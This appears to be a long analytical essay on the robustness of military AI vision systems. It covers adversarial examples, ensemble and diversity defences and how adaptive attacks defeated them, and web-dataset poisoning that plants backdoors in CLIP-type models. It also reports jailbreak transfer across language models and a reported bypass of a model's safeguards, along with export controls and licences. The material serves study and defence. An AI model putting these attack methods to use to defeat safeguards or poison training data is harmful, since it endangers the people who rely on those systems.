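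A radio operator whose key has leaked needs only a new key, but an evolved network has no obvious key to replace. Its structure and weights are in every copy, so an enemy who extracts them from one captured drone knows the network in all the others. The owner would then have to evolve and train a new network and install it across the fleet.

An attacker can also get partial results from the wrong network, whereas an almost correct cipher key is normally useless. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of the network evolved by Operiano and colleagues from 81.09% to 53.99%. The attacker in that test did not know the evolved structure and had not tried to imitate it. An attacker who could query the system might do better by training a copy on its outputs or evolving attacks against it.

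Secrecy can still be useful under this principle. An armed force gains time if its enemy has to capture a working drone, extract the network and design a new attack, and in a war that delay may justify keeping the network secret. But the owner should assume that the delay will end, and should know how well the network performs against an attacker who has a copy of it. In the 2022 tests, the networks' accuracy under such attacks was usually close to 0%.

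The random choices made during evolution might serve as a kind of key. Armed forces could keep only these choices secret and assume that an enemy knows the algorithm, the training data and the scoring rule. Each run would produce a different network. This would work only if adversarial examples made on the network from one run failed against networks from other runs.

That would be easy to test in a laboratory. One team would evolve a network, and another would run the same algorithm with different random choices, then use its own network to make examples that attack the first team's. None of the experiments above did this. Their adversaries used either the evolved network itself or standard hand-designed networks and defended versions of them. Those standard and defended networks probably resembled the evolved network less than one from a second run would. The untested case, where the attacker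 has a similar network but not the same one, matters most for a claim of unpredictability.

The results of evolution may also be somewhat predictable. Valentim and colleagues started every NERO-Net run from the same NSGA-Net structure and allowed only certain building blocks. Such choices save time, but they give an adversary who knows the method a good idea of where to start. Even very different structures may learn similar weaknesses from the same data, which would also limit the protection an armed force gets from running several models.

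### Can large pretrained models evolve?

Evolutionary search requires training many candidate networks, which is feasible for small networks but takes a great deal of computation for large ones. Each NERO-Net run evaluated 400 networks and trained each for up to 30 minutes, for a total of up to 200 hours. The best of them had 26.72 million weights, while Meta's image encoder DINOv3 has about 260 times as many.

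Suppose one training run for a large encoder costs $1 million. Training 400 full-sized candidates would then cost $400 million, not counting the cost of attack tests. Feldman and colleagues accepted that models developed in secure settings would cost more, but a search of this size would repeat training, the most expensive step, 400 times.

Researchers can reduce the computation needed to evolve a network. MORAS-SH, one of the methods in the survey, lets candidates share weights and predicts how well they will do with a model that takes less computation, so it does not need to train every candidate fully. A developer could also evolve a small network and build a larger version of the winner. Neither shortcut guarantees that the resistance to attack will carry over to the full-sized network, and all the image experiments above used small pictures and modest networks.

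Starting from a pretrained model would save the most money, but it would bring back the problem evolution was supposed to solve. An algorithm could copy a public encoder and, as in GNARL, add connections with a weight of zero. The copy would at first behave exactly like the original, so it would make the same mistakes on the same adversarial examples. Later changes might remove those weaknesses, but only if they moved the embeddings well away from where the attacker expects them, and changes that large could also damage what the encoder had learned.

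Alternatively, the developer could leave the encoder frozen and evolve only the classifier on top. Dong and colleagues recommend evolving the parts of a system that take few resources to test and strongly influence its performance or safety. The classifier takes few resources to test, but evolving it does not solve the problem in the encoder, because even an unusual classifier cannot recover information the frozen encoder has lost.

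Two methods in the survey suggest more practical uses for evolution with pretrained models. ER-APT evolves adversarial examples and uses them to tune the text prompts of a vision-language model, without searching for a new structure. Module Switching searches for ways to combine parts of several pretrained models so that a backdoor stops working but the model still performs normally. It addresses an inherited weakness directly, without requiring the developer to train hundreds of large models from scratch.

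### The mismatch with repurposing

Evolving an army's own networks does not prevent the repurposing in the 2019 example, because the terrorist organisation can still download and use a public face model.

A more generous reading of the proposal is that the army could use evolved networks in the systems that detect and shoot down hostile drones, so that the organisation could not use a public model to work out how to hide its drones from them. That would be useful protection against adversarial examples, but it would not make the face model any worse at recognising its victim.

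Evolution could even help the attacker. A defender who knows which public model a hostile drone uses can look for patterns that fool it, and the drone's makers can reduce this risk by evolving their own network. A state could afford to do this, but the poorly supported groups in the 2019 warning probably could not, since they use public models to avoid the cost of development.

Evolution could address repurposing only if the companies that publish models used it and included resistance to adaptation in the score. A candidate's score might be the lower of its accuracy on permitted tasks and its error rate on a forbidden task after a simulated adversary has fine-tuned it for that task. This would be an evolutionary version of Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models. None of the eight defences in the survey's table uses such a score. The search would take a lot of computation because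 every candidate would need its own simulated adversary.

This approach would also have the same problem as other attempts to block targeting, which is that the permitted and forbidden tasks can be the same. In that case, a model with 90% accuracy would score 10 under this rule, and one with 50% accuracy would score 50. Evolution would select the less accurate model, and a rescue team would have to use it too.

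## Does using several different models give resilience?

Using several models helps only if the same input does not fool most of them at once. An attacker who has only one of the models often does much worse against a varied group. But if the attacker has every model, they can attack them all together, and published model groups that relied on diversity alone lost nearly all their accuracy under such attacks.

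### One flaw everywhere

Feldman and colleagues used the word "monoculture" for reliance on a single best model. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of genetically similar plants. If an army put the same encoder into its drones, air defences and border cameras, a pattern that worked against one might work against all three.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that if many organisations adopt the same algorithm for decisions such as hiring and lending, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone and nothing unexpected happens. Weapon systems do not compete for the same applicants, so this result does not apply to them directly, but the concern about shared errors does.

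Systems that share a component do not always fail on the same inputs. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems trained on the same data often failed the same people, but that building systems on the same foundation model, unexpectedly, did not always have this effect. However, those experiments measured ordinary errors, and an attacker looks for inputs that make several systems fail together.

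### What a vote can achieve

Suppose an attack fools each of three models 30% of the time, and the system goes with the majority. If the failures are independent, the attack fools at least two models with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

or 21.6%. If the failures always coincide, the vote fails 30% of the time, and the two extra models add nothing.

Adding models can't make up for failures that largely coincide. Suppose that for 80% of inputs the attack either fools every model or fools none, and that for the rest the failures are independent. A system of three models then fails 28.3% of the time, and a system of nine fails 26.0% of the time. Adding more models can't bring the rate below 24%, so three models whose failures are fully independent do better than any number of these.

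A majority vote of three models can also fail more often than a single model, because the attacker needs to fool only two of them. If 15% of attacks fool only the first and second models, 15% only the first and third, 15% only the second and third, and the rest fool none, each model fails 30% of the time but the vote fails 45% of the time. Voting is also worse than a single model against a strong attack. An attack that fools each model 70% of the time, independently, fools the majority 78.4% of the time.

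Engineers learned long ago not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor, which different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed together more often than they would have by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment in which 48 programs written by AI coding agents also shared many failures. It cites a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

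### Counting the attacks

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct measure of shared weakness. The score is the smallest number of different attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. A group of eight models scores 1/8 if one altered input defeats them all, and 1 if each model needs its own attack.

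The first experiment compared three groups of networks that read handwritten digits. Networks in the first group differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also differed in training settings and in which part of the data they used, and those in the third differed in structure as well. The third group took substantially more attacks to fool than the other two. Its networks may also have been harder to fool individually, which would raise the score even if they shared weaknesses.

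The same researchers then trained 20 varied networks on labels from one "teacher" network. It then took fewer attacks to defeat 85% of them, although each network was still about as hard to fool as before. Testing the networks individually would therefore not have revealed the change.

The researchers found a similar pattern in language models, where an attack is extra text that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. Defeating all eight models in a group from five developers took 5.4 attacks on average. After they fine-tuned all eight on answers from DeepSeek-R1, it took 4.1, and after further tuning on answers from Claude Opus 4.6, it took 3.8. Part of the drop may have occurred because the individual models became weaker. In a separate group of small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% and the group score fell by 15.0%.

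An army that buys models from several companies to avoid a monoculture may get products that share more weaknesses than it expects, if those companies distilled the same leading model.

### Training models to fail differently

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs a system combines. Several methods train the members to have different weaknesses. Tianyu Pang and colleagues published one of the earliest, ADP, in 2019. It encourages the members to agree on the most likely class but rank the others differently.

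Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, targeted the weaknesses themselves. For two members, A and B, the method works like this:

1. Take a picture of a dog and alter it slightly, so that one of A's internal layers responds as it would to a picture of a ship.
2. Train B to classify the altered picture as a dog.
3. Swap the roles of A and B, and repeat with new pictures.

Model B learns not to rely on the details that misled model A. In an ensemble of three models, 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one model also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under ADP. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work.

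Suppose an attacker has one of the three models in an ensemble and can always fool it, and the attack transfers to each of the other two independently. The attack then defeats a majority vote about 10% of the time if the transfer rate is 5%, and about 88% of the time if the rate is 65%. Reducing transfer is therefore very useful against this attacker.

*TRS* (2021) added a condition. Like the method of Operiano and colleagues, it works with input gradients. It trains each pair of models to keep down

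λ₁ × |cos(angle between their gradients)| + λ₂ × (the greatest total length of the two gradients near the picture),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. The first term is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. The second makes the models smoother, so that their predictions change less abruptly as the picture changes. Without it, two models can have gradients at right angles at one picture and still share a weakness very close by.

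The paper compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using a 50-step attack by an opponent with full access to the ensemble. The table gives adversarial accuracy under two limits on the change to each pixel, in brightness steps:

| Training method | About 2.5 steps | About 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, first term only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, both terms | 50.5% | 15.1% |

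Smoothness accounts for most of the difference between the last two rows, and it also makes a single model harder to fool. Even the best ensemble lost most of its accuracy at 5 steps, and many studies allow 8. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DVERGE spreads out weaknesses but doesn't remove them. They recommend combining it with adversarial training, but the combination did worse than adversarial training alone when an attacker with full access made larger changes.

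### Changing models over time

A moving target defence varies which model is in use, so an attacker can't be sure which one to prepare for. Sailik Sengupta, Tathagata Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati applied the idea to image classifiers in *MTDeep* (2017), which picks a network at random for each picture. They reported fewer errors on adversarial pictures and high accuracy on ordinary ones.

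If a system picks one of three models at random, an attack built for one of them succeeds whenever the system picks that model. Otherwise it succeeds at the transfer rate, which is how often an attack built for one model also works on another. At a transfer rate of 5%, the attack succeeds about 37% of the time against random choice and 10% against a majority vote of all three models. At 65%, it succeeds about 77% of the time against random choice and 88% against the vote. Voting is therefore safer when the models share few weaknesses, and random choice is safer when they share many.

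Choosing models at random also favours whichever side needs only one success in many attempts. A pattern printed on a vehicle to hide it from a drone may have to work in many successive frames, and one frame processed by an unaffected model could reveal the vehicle. But if the pattern is meant to make a bus look like a tank, a single frame processed by an affected model may be enough to trigger a strike.

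An army could instead give different models to different drones. The average failure rate would stay the same, but the whole fleet would be less likely to fail together. With three independent models that each fail 30% of the time, all three fail on the same input 2.7% of the time. An enemy that captures one drone also gets only one of the models, whereas an enemy that captures a drone carrying an ensemble gets every model in it. Feldman and colleagues wanted armed forces to keep revising their models for a similar reason, but a new model helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the one the enemy captured.

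### Attacks on the whole ensemble

Ensembles have done poorly against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them. Three were ensembles:

- **ADP** had a reported accuracy of 48% under a limit of about 2.5 steps. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0%.
- **Error-correcting codes** train many networks to answer different yes-or-no questions about a picture, so that a few wrong answers should not change the result. Accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%, with changes of up to 8 steps.
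- **EMPIR** takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Its accuracy fell to 1.5% under the same 8-step limit.

The attack on ADP used existing techniques. The original test stopped after 10 steps, before the attack had found its strongest examples. Larger steps lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running the attack for 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different one caused the rest of the drop. *TRS* reported 9.0% accuracy for ADP under this limit, so its figures for the other methods may also be too high.

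Later tests had similar results. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that an ensemble based on transforming the input was less robust than expected under adaptive attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that combines predictions from several layers of one network and several versions of the picture, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of this evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

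These attackers could see every model. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks prepared on a different model typically succeed less than half the time, so an ensemble can still be useful while an enemy has no copy of it. *CARE* (2024), a review of work on ensembles for security, found it unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust.

### ZePAD

Many of these ensembles consist of small networks trained from scratch. ZePAD, which Lei and colleagues presented in 2026 as a rival to the Gen-AF defence, is designed for systems built on public encoders. It combines three:

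1. The public encoder that the developer wants to use, after adversarial fine-tuning.
2. Another public encoder, pretrained by a different method and also adversarially fine-tuned.
3. An encoder that the developer trains locally on ordinary pictures only.

Each encoder has its own classifier, which gives a probability for every class. The system doesn't choose one encoder's answer. It averages all three, giving more weight to the more confident ones. If m is a classifier's highest probability, its weight is proportional to

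m × e^(3(m − 0.5)).

If the top probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 for the two tuned encoders and 0.5 for the local one, the three encoders get weights of 55%, 36% and 9% respectively. Lei and colleagues expect the local encoder to be more confident on ordinary pictures and the tuned ones to be more confident on adversarial pictures.

They tested ZePAD with encoders from 11 training methods on six datasets. The attack was AdvEncoder, with changes of up to 10 steps. This table gives averages for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, compared with using the public encoder alone:

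| Task | Clean accuracy, one encoder | Clean accuracy, ZePAD | Adversarial accuracy, one encoder | Adversarial accuracy, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% | 22.41% | 78.27% |
| STL10 | 82.63% | 82.51% | 52.03% | 73.13% |
| Animals | 88.52% | 98.14% | 54.22% | 88.46% |
| Traffic signs | 79.18% | 94.51% | 17.22% | 74.93% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.09% | 73.41% | 33.15% | 62.48% |
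| House numbers | 66.41% | 94.59% | 13.11% | 86.97% |

The large gains in clean accuracy probably come mostly from the local encoder, which was trained on images from the task itself. The gains were smallest where the public encoder already suited the task. Despite the "zero sacrifice" in the paper's title, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.83 percentage points with one training method.

The method needs only one round of adversarial fine-tuning for several tasks, but this lowers accuracy. When Lei and colleagues did this fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and then used the system on house numbers, adversarial accuracy was 59.47% instead of 86.97%.

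One experiment separates the effect of diversity from that of adversarial training, using an attack prepared on one public encoder. On animal pictures, a single encoder had 35.46% adversarial accuracy. Combining three encoders without adversarial tuning raised this to 59.40%, and tuning raised it to 74.71%. The weighting formula mattered much less than diversity. In another test, simple averaging gave 75.84% and confidence weighting 77.74%. Adding more public encoders did not reliably improve the results.

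Lei and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the complete system. In what they call the white-box test, the attacker knows both public encoders and their pretraining data, and runs existing attacks on those encoders. Average adversarial accuracy ranged from 52.35% to 89.10% across the six tasks. But this attacker does not use the fine-tuned weights, the local encoder or the weighting formula, all of which would be on a captured drone.

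The formula could become a weakness. Suppose an attack makes the local encoder's classifier 99% sure of a wrong answer, while the other two each give the right answer 60%. The local encoder then gets 73% of the weight and the system gives the wrong answer, although a majority vote would have been right. The local encoder is an obvious target because it has had no adversarial training. The two tuned encoders might still make ZePAD harder to fool than the ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues defeated, but measuring how much harder would require attacking all three encoders and the formula together.

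### Are large models becoming more alike?

Models' failures may become less independent as the models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argued that capable models are converging on similar representations of the world. It compared which inputs each model places close together in its latent space, and found that more capable image models agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with image models, though the highest score for such a pair was only about 0.16 out of 1.

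*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a later study by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, disputes part of this. They found that common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to agree on which inputs are close neighbours.

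Models can agree on ordinary inputs without sharing weaknesses. The members of the DVERGE ensemble classified most ordinary pictures correctly, yet few attacks transferred between them. But they were small networks, trained specifically to fail differently. Without such training, large models seem to share weaknesses. The X-Transfer attack, for example, worked on unseen CLIP encoders. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence from many pairs of language models that errors become more correlated as capability rises. An army should therefore expect its best models to share failures until tests show otherwise.

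### Different data or different sensors

Models with different structures often share training data. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that language models from different families may learn from the same web pages and be trained in similar ways. Yang and colleagues cite research in which image networks trained separately on the same pictures learned to rely on similar fragile details.

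The evidence doesn't yet show whether training models on different data makes them more diverse than giving them different structures does. In the handwriting experiment, varying the structure had the clearest effect, but all the networks learned from the same dataset of digits. ZePAD's 11 public encoders all had the same basic structure, yet combining encoders trained in different ways still helped. A fair test would vary structure, data and training method separately, then count the attacks needed to defeat each group of models.

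Using different sensors is more promising against printed patterns. Paint that confuses an ordinary camera may have little effect on a thermal camera, which records heat. But in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), Xingxing Wei and colleagues made a single patch that misled both a visible-light detector and an infrared one. A second sensor still makes an attack harder to design, since one object has to fool both, but smoke or heavy rain may degrade both sensors.

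### Costs in the field

Running several models takes more computing power than running one, and computing power is scarce on a small drone. In Lei and colleagues' test on a desktop graphics card, ZePAD took about 32% longer than a single encoder and used 2.3 times as much memory. Those encoders were small, whereas three encoders the size of DINOv3, with 7 billion weights each, would need about 42 gigabytes for the weights alone, at two bytes per weight.

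Testing also takes more work. The models have to be tested together as well as separately, because resilience depends mainly on how often they fail on the same input. An army that regularly replaces its models would have to repeat the joint tests each time, both in ordinary conditions and under attack.

An army also has to decide what the system does when the models disagree. It could allow a strike only if all three models identify a military target, which would protect civilians better but miss more real targets. Suppose again that an attack fools each model 30% of the time, independently. If the attack aims to make a bus look like a tank, this rule cuts its success rate from 21.6% under majority voting to 2.7%. But if the attack aims to hide a real tank, fooling any one model is enough, so its success rate rises from 21.6% to 65.7%.

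Disagreements also occur without an attack. If three models are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one is wrong on about 14% of inputs. A human operator could review those cases, but not if jamming has cut the drone's radio link. The drone must then follow a rule its designers chose in advance, and an enemy who knows the rule can try to cause disagreement on purpose.

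## What can governments and armed forces do besides changing the model?

Governments and AI companies can keep the most advanced closed models from some hostile actors for a time, but their rules have almost no effect on a small vision model that people have already downloaded. Armed forces have more control over their own systems and can trace where a model came from, test it against attacks, train a separate one, or have people monitor it in combat. These steps help much more against weaknesses inherited from a pretrained model than against the repurposing of such models for targeting.

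### Licences

Meta's terms for Llama 2 banned military use and espionage. When Reuters reported on ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot built on that model, Meta called any use by the PLA unauthorised. Within days, Meta announced an exception for American agencies and contractors working on national security, and for some allied countries. The terms therefore depend on who the user is as well as what the user does.

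Meta's licence for its vision model DINOv3 prohibits military use. Meta released the model's predecessor, DINOv2, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such ban, so someone who objects to the ban can use the older encoder without breaking any terms.

A model with such a ban is also not "open source" in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative's definition does not let a licence exclude a field of use. Many recent versions of the object detector YOLO carry the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires people who distribute a modified version to share their code. A drone maker could use the software to aim a weapon without breaking this licence, but might break it by selling the drone and keeping the code secret.

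Normally only a model's owner can enforce its licence, by going to court. Meta, for example, would have to discover the misuse, identify the user, and find a court whose orders the user would obey. An American court cannot make China's Academy of Military Science delete a file. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, because a training run, rather than a person, produces them.

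Licences influence companies that have customers and assets to lose, but a terrorist organisation would ignore them. A European drone maker, for example, would probably not build a product on an encoder whose licence forbids it.

### Account checks and misuse reports

A company that sells access to a model without releasing the weights can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that general-purpose models make it cheaper to turn civilian AI to military use, and that such policies affect how easily people can do so. Hickey works at OpenAI, which since 2025 has required some customers to verify their identity before using its advanced models. Anthropic has refused service to companies with majority Chinese ownership since the same year.

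Misuse reports show some of what the checks catch. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut down accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups. One group, linked to Russian military intelligence, had used the models to research satellite communications and radar imaging.

A year later, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to fix code for a social media surveillance tool. The tool's operators claimed that it sent Chinese authorities reports on protests in Western countries. It appeared to run on one of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI could stop helping with the code, but it could not switch off a downloaded model on someone else's computer.

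Privacy commitments also limit what a provider sees. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said that it does not read such customers' data, and it acted only after journalists found the problem. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere by then.

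Account checks matter for targeting mainly when people use online models for planning and intelligence work. They do not affect a face encoder or an object detector that runs on the drone. Even online, a determined customer can use proxies to get around the checks, as the six Chinese companies accused of distilling American models allegedly did.

### Export controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian technologies companies need a licence to export. In January 2025 it issued a rule that put the weights of some AI models on its control list for the first time. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required a licence for every destination. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms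 that it excluded models whose weights are freely available.

The threshold was also far above anything a vision model needs. The final training run of DINOv3 took about 61,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The run therefore used at most about

61,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ operations,

or one 450th of the threshold. Most face encoders and object detectors are far smaller than DINOv3.

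The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The next attempt came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

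The order concerned hacking rather than targeting. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to discover software flaws, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations the government had approved.

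Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that such an order might control: a model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any use of it. Weights are the clearest case, since whoever has them has the technology, and use is the least clear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has usually reserved the term "release" for handing over something like source code, whereas a person who uses Fable receives only answers. The government could reply that a customer can use those answers to train a copy of the model. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

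The export regulations exempt software that is already widely distributed, according to Harvard Law Review, and that would include a public encoder. Even without the exemption, a licence requirement could not remove copies already on computers abroad.

An earlier BIS rule came closer to the 2019 warning. From January 2020, exporters needed a licence to send certain software for analysing satellite and aerial images to any country except Canada. The rule covered programs that let a user mark examples of an object and then trained a neural network to find more of them. Someone could use such a program to build a detector like MizarVision's. But the rule applied only to software specially designed for the job, with a particular set of features, and a programmer can do the same work with free general-purpose tools.

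Inspectors would also struggle to tell a military project from a civilian one. Hickey rates data and algorithms as poor indicators because both kinds of project use the same ones, and considers computing power the most promising input to monitor. Monitoring computing power might reveal a large new training run, but a group that fine-tunes a detector on one desktop computer would use too little for anyone to notice.

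### The case for open release

Rules that stopped companies from publishing weights could apply to future vision models, but civilian users would lose access to those weights too. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, used DINOv3 to measure tree height in part of Kenya from satellite images. According to Meta, this cut the average error from 4.1 metres to 1.2. Few conservation groups could have trained such an encoder themselves, and an online service would have been a poor substitute for people with many images and little money.

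Publishing a model also helps people find its flaws. Independent researchers designed the AdvEncoder attack and the Gen-AF defence with public encoders. If a model were kept private, only its makers, and any thief or enemy who captured a copy, could test it this thoroughly. Users who hold the weights can also keep running a model if a supplier or government withdraws access, as the June order did to every customer of two models in one evening.

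When someone finds a way around an online model's safeguards, the company running it can change the model for everybody, but nobody can do this for the copies of YOLO already on hard drives.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can do with existing tools. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government keep monitoring for new risks.

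By this standard, another ordinary object detector adds very little risk. A model that could reliably recognise faces from a small drone at 300 metres might add a great deal, because the best systems in the BRIAR tests still missed many people. The developer of such a model would have good reason to test it on aerial footage before deciding whether to publish it.

### Limits on satellite images

Governments can also restrict the images a model works on. The US government can stop American satellite companies from releasing images of sensitive places, a power known as shutter control. During the Iran war, Planet Labs first delayed some images by 14 days, then withheld them altogether.

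Delay protects things that move. Suppose aircraft stay in one parking place for three days on average, and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that an aircraft is still in the same place d days after the picture is

e^(−d/3).

It is 72% after one day and about 1% after 14 days. The same delay does not protect a headquarters building, because the building stays in the same place.

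The limits apply only to American companies. Asia Times notes that MizarVision is outside the US government's reach and that no international agreement covers the military use of commercial satellite images. A treaty would need China's consent, and Chinese companies drew the most attention by publishing such images.

Foreign competition has weakened such limits before. A 1996 American law barred companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign suppliers. In 2020 the United States relaxed the limit from 2 metres per pixel to 0.4, after foreign companies began selling sharper images.

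Withholding images also makes it harder to check what armed forces have done. The New York Times used satellite images to confirm that an American strike had hit an Iranian primary school. Scientific American argues that without the images, the world might have had to weigh conflicting government accounts.

Restricting access to satellite imagery is the only access measure that can make an already downloaded vision model less useful, because a detector can't find aircraft in images it doesn't have. But it works only against attackers who depend on someone else's satellite, since an attacker with a drone can take their own pictures.

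### Personal data

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that governments have focused on computing thresholds and access to weights and neglected training data. Companies train commercial models on personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues believe this connects ordinary people's data to surveillance systems and target lists, so they want developers to remove this information from training data.

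One of their examples is a 2024 project that added face recognition to Meta's smart glasses. A commercial service found web pages with pictures of a stranger's face, and a language model worked out the person's name and job from those pages. This is a real danger, but removing personal data from the language model's training would not have prevented it, because the model got those details from the web pages.

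The same difficulty arises with face recognition aboard a drone, because the encoder does not need to have seen the target before. Developers could remove all faces from the training data with little loss of performance in a general-purpose encoder. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Kaiyu Yang, Jacqueline Yau and colleagues blurred the faces in a large set of training images, and accuracy at recognising objects fell by no more than about one percentage point.

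However, they also adapted the resulting encoders to other tasks, including describing faces, such as whether a person is smiling. The encoders did about as well as those trained on unblurred pictures. This suggests that an encoder can learn features useful for faces without seeing clear ones, though it is not a direct test of face recognition, because describing a face is easier than identifying its owner.

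Khlaaf and colleagues make a stronger case for government limits on the flow of personal data. A February 2024 executive order limited sales of Americans' bulk personal data to hostile countries, and they want similar limits on models trained on such data. An attacker who wants to kill one person needs a photograph and a recent location. Good encoders are already free, so keeping location records from data brokers would probably hinder such an attacker more than any change to a training set.

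### Tracing a model's origins

Builders of safety-critical systems keep records of every component and development step, a practice called traceability. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that armed forces cannot do this for most commercial models. The training data comes from unknown parts of the web, and many unidentified workers label examples or rate answers. Any of them could introduce a flaw, by accident or on purpose.

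One of their sources, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2024) by Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues, examined datasets that list the web addresses of pictures instead of storing the pictures. Some addresses were on domains whose registrations had lapsed, so anyone could buy those domains and put different pictures there for the next developer to download. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million pictures. Carlini and Terzis had earlier planted a backdoor in a CLIP-type model by corrupting the same share of its data.

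To defend against this trick, the publisher of the collection records a short fingerprint, or hash, of each picture, and the developer rejects any download whose hash does not match. This works only if the original picture was harmless, and it will raise false alarms when websites resize their pictures.

Traceability also makes repairs possible. If an army learns that a public encoder contains a backdoor, it needs to know which of its drones, cameras and air defences use that encoder. Without records, it would have to examine them all or wait for a failure. But even complete records do not protect against ordinary adversarial examples, because a model trained only on genuine pictures can still have weak spots.

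### The cost of separate models

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may need to insulate their systems from commercial models, and should find out whether they can build their own. Feldman and colleagues suggested the same in 2019. A rich state could afford to build its own vision model. Renting H100 chips for 61,000 hours at $3 an hour would cost about $180,000. Failed experiments, salaries and collecting pictures would add to this, but the total would still be small by the standards of weapons programmes.

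Insulation would cost much more for language models, because leading ones are far more expensive to train and their capabilities may be out of date within months. Cutting military systems off from commercial products can also make users less productive. An American official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to email.

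Khlaaf and colleagues accept that separate models would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract information from the models' answers. The X-Transfer results suggest that a model trained in secret may also share weak spots with public ones.

Military training data doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon trained early vision models for its Maven programme on thousands of hours of drone footage. In 2019, during the raid that killed the leader of the Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha that American soldiers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his account.

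The detector correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify who was in it, and a separate training programme would not have changed that. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes that relied on Maven is secret, so the data cannot show how much Maven itself contributed.

### Commercial models in Maven

The Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction from what Khlaaf and colleagues recommend. Maven began in 2017 as a way to sort drone footage. Palantir, an American software company, has since built it into the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite pictures, radar signals, communications and other data to suggest targets and weapons. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders could then produce ranked lists of targets, such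 as missile batteries, and update them within minutes of a strike.

The White House says the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about one every four minutes. Maven helped choose the most important targets, and officers were supposed to review each one.

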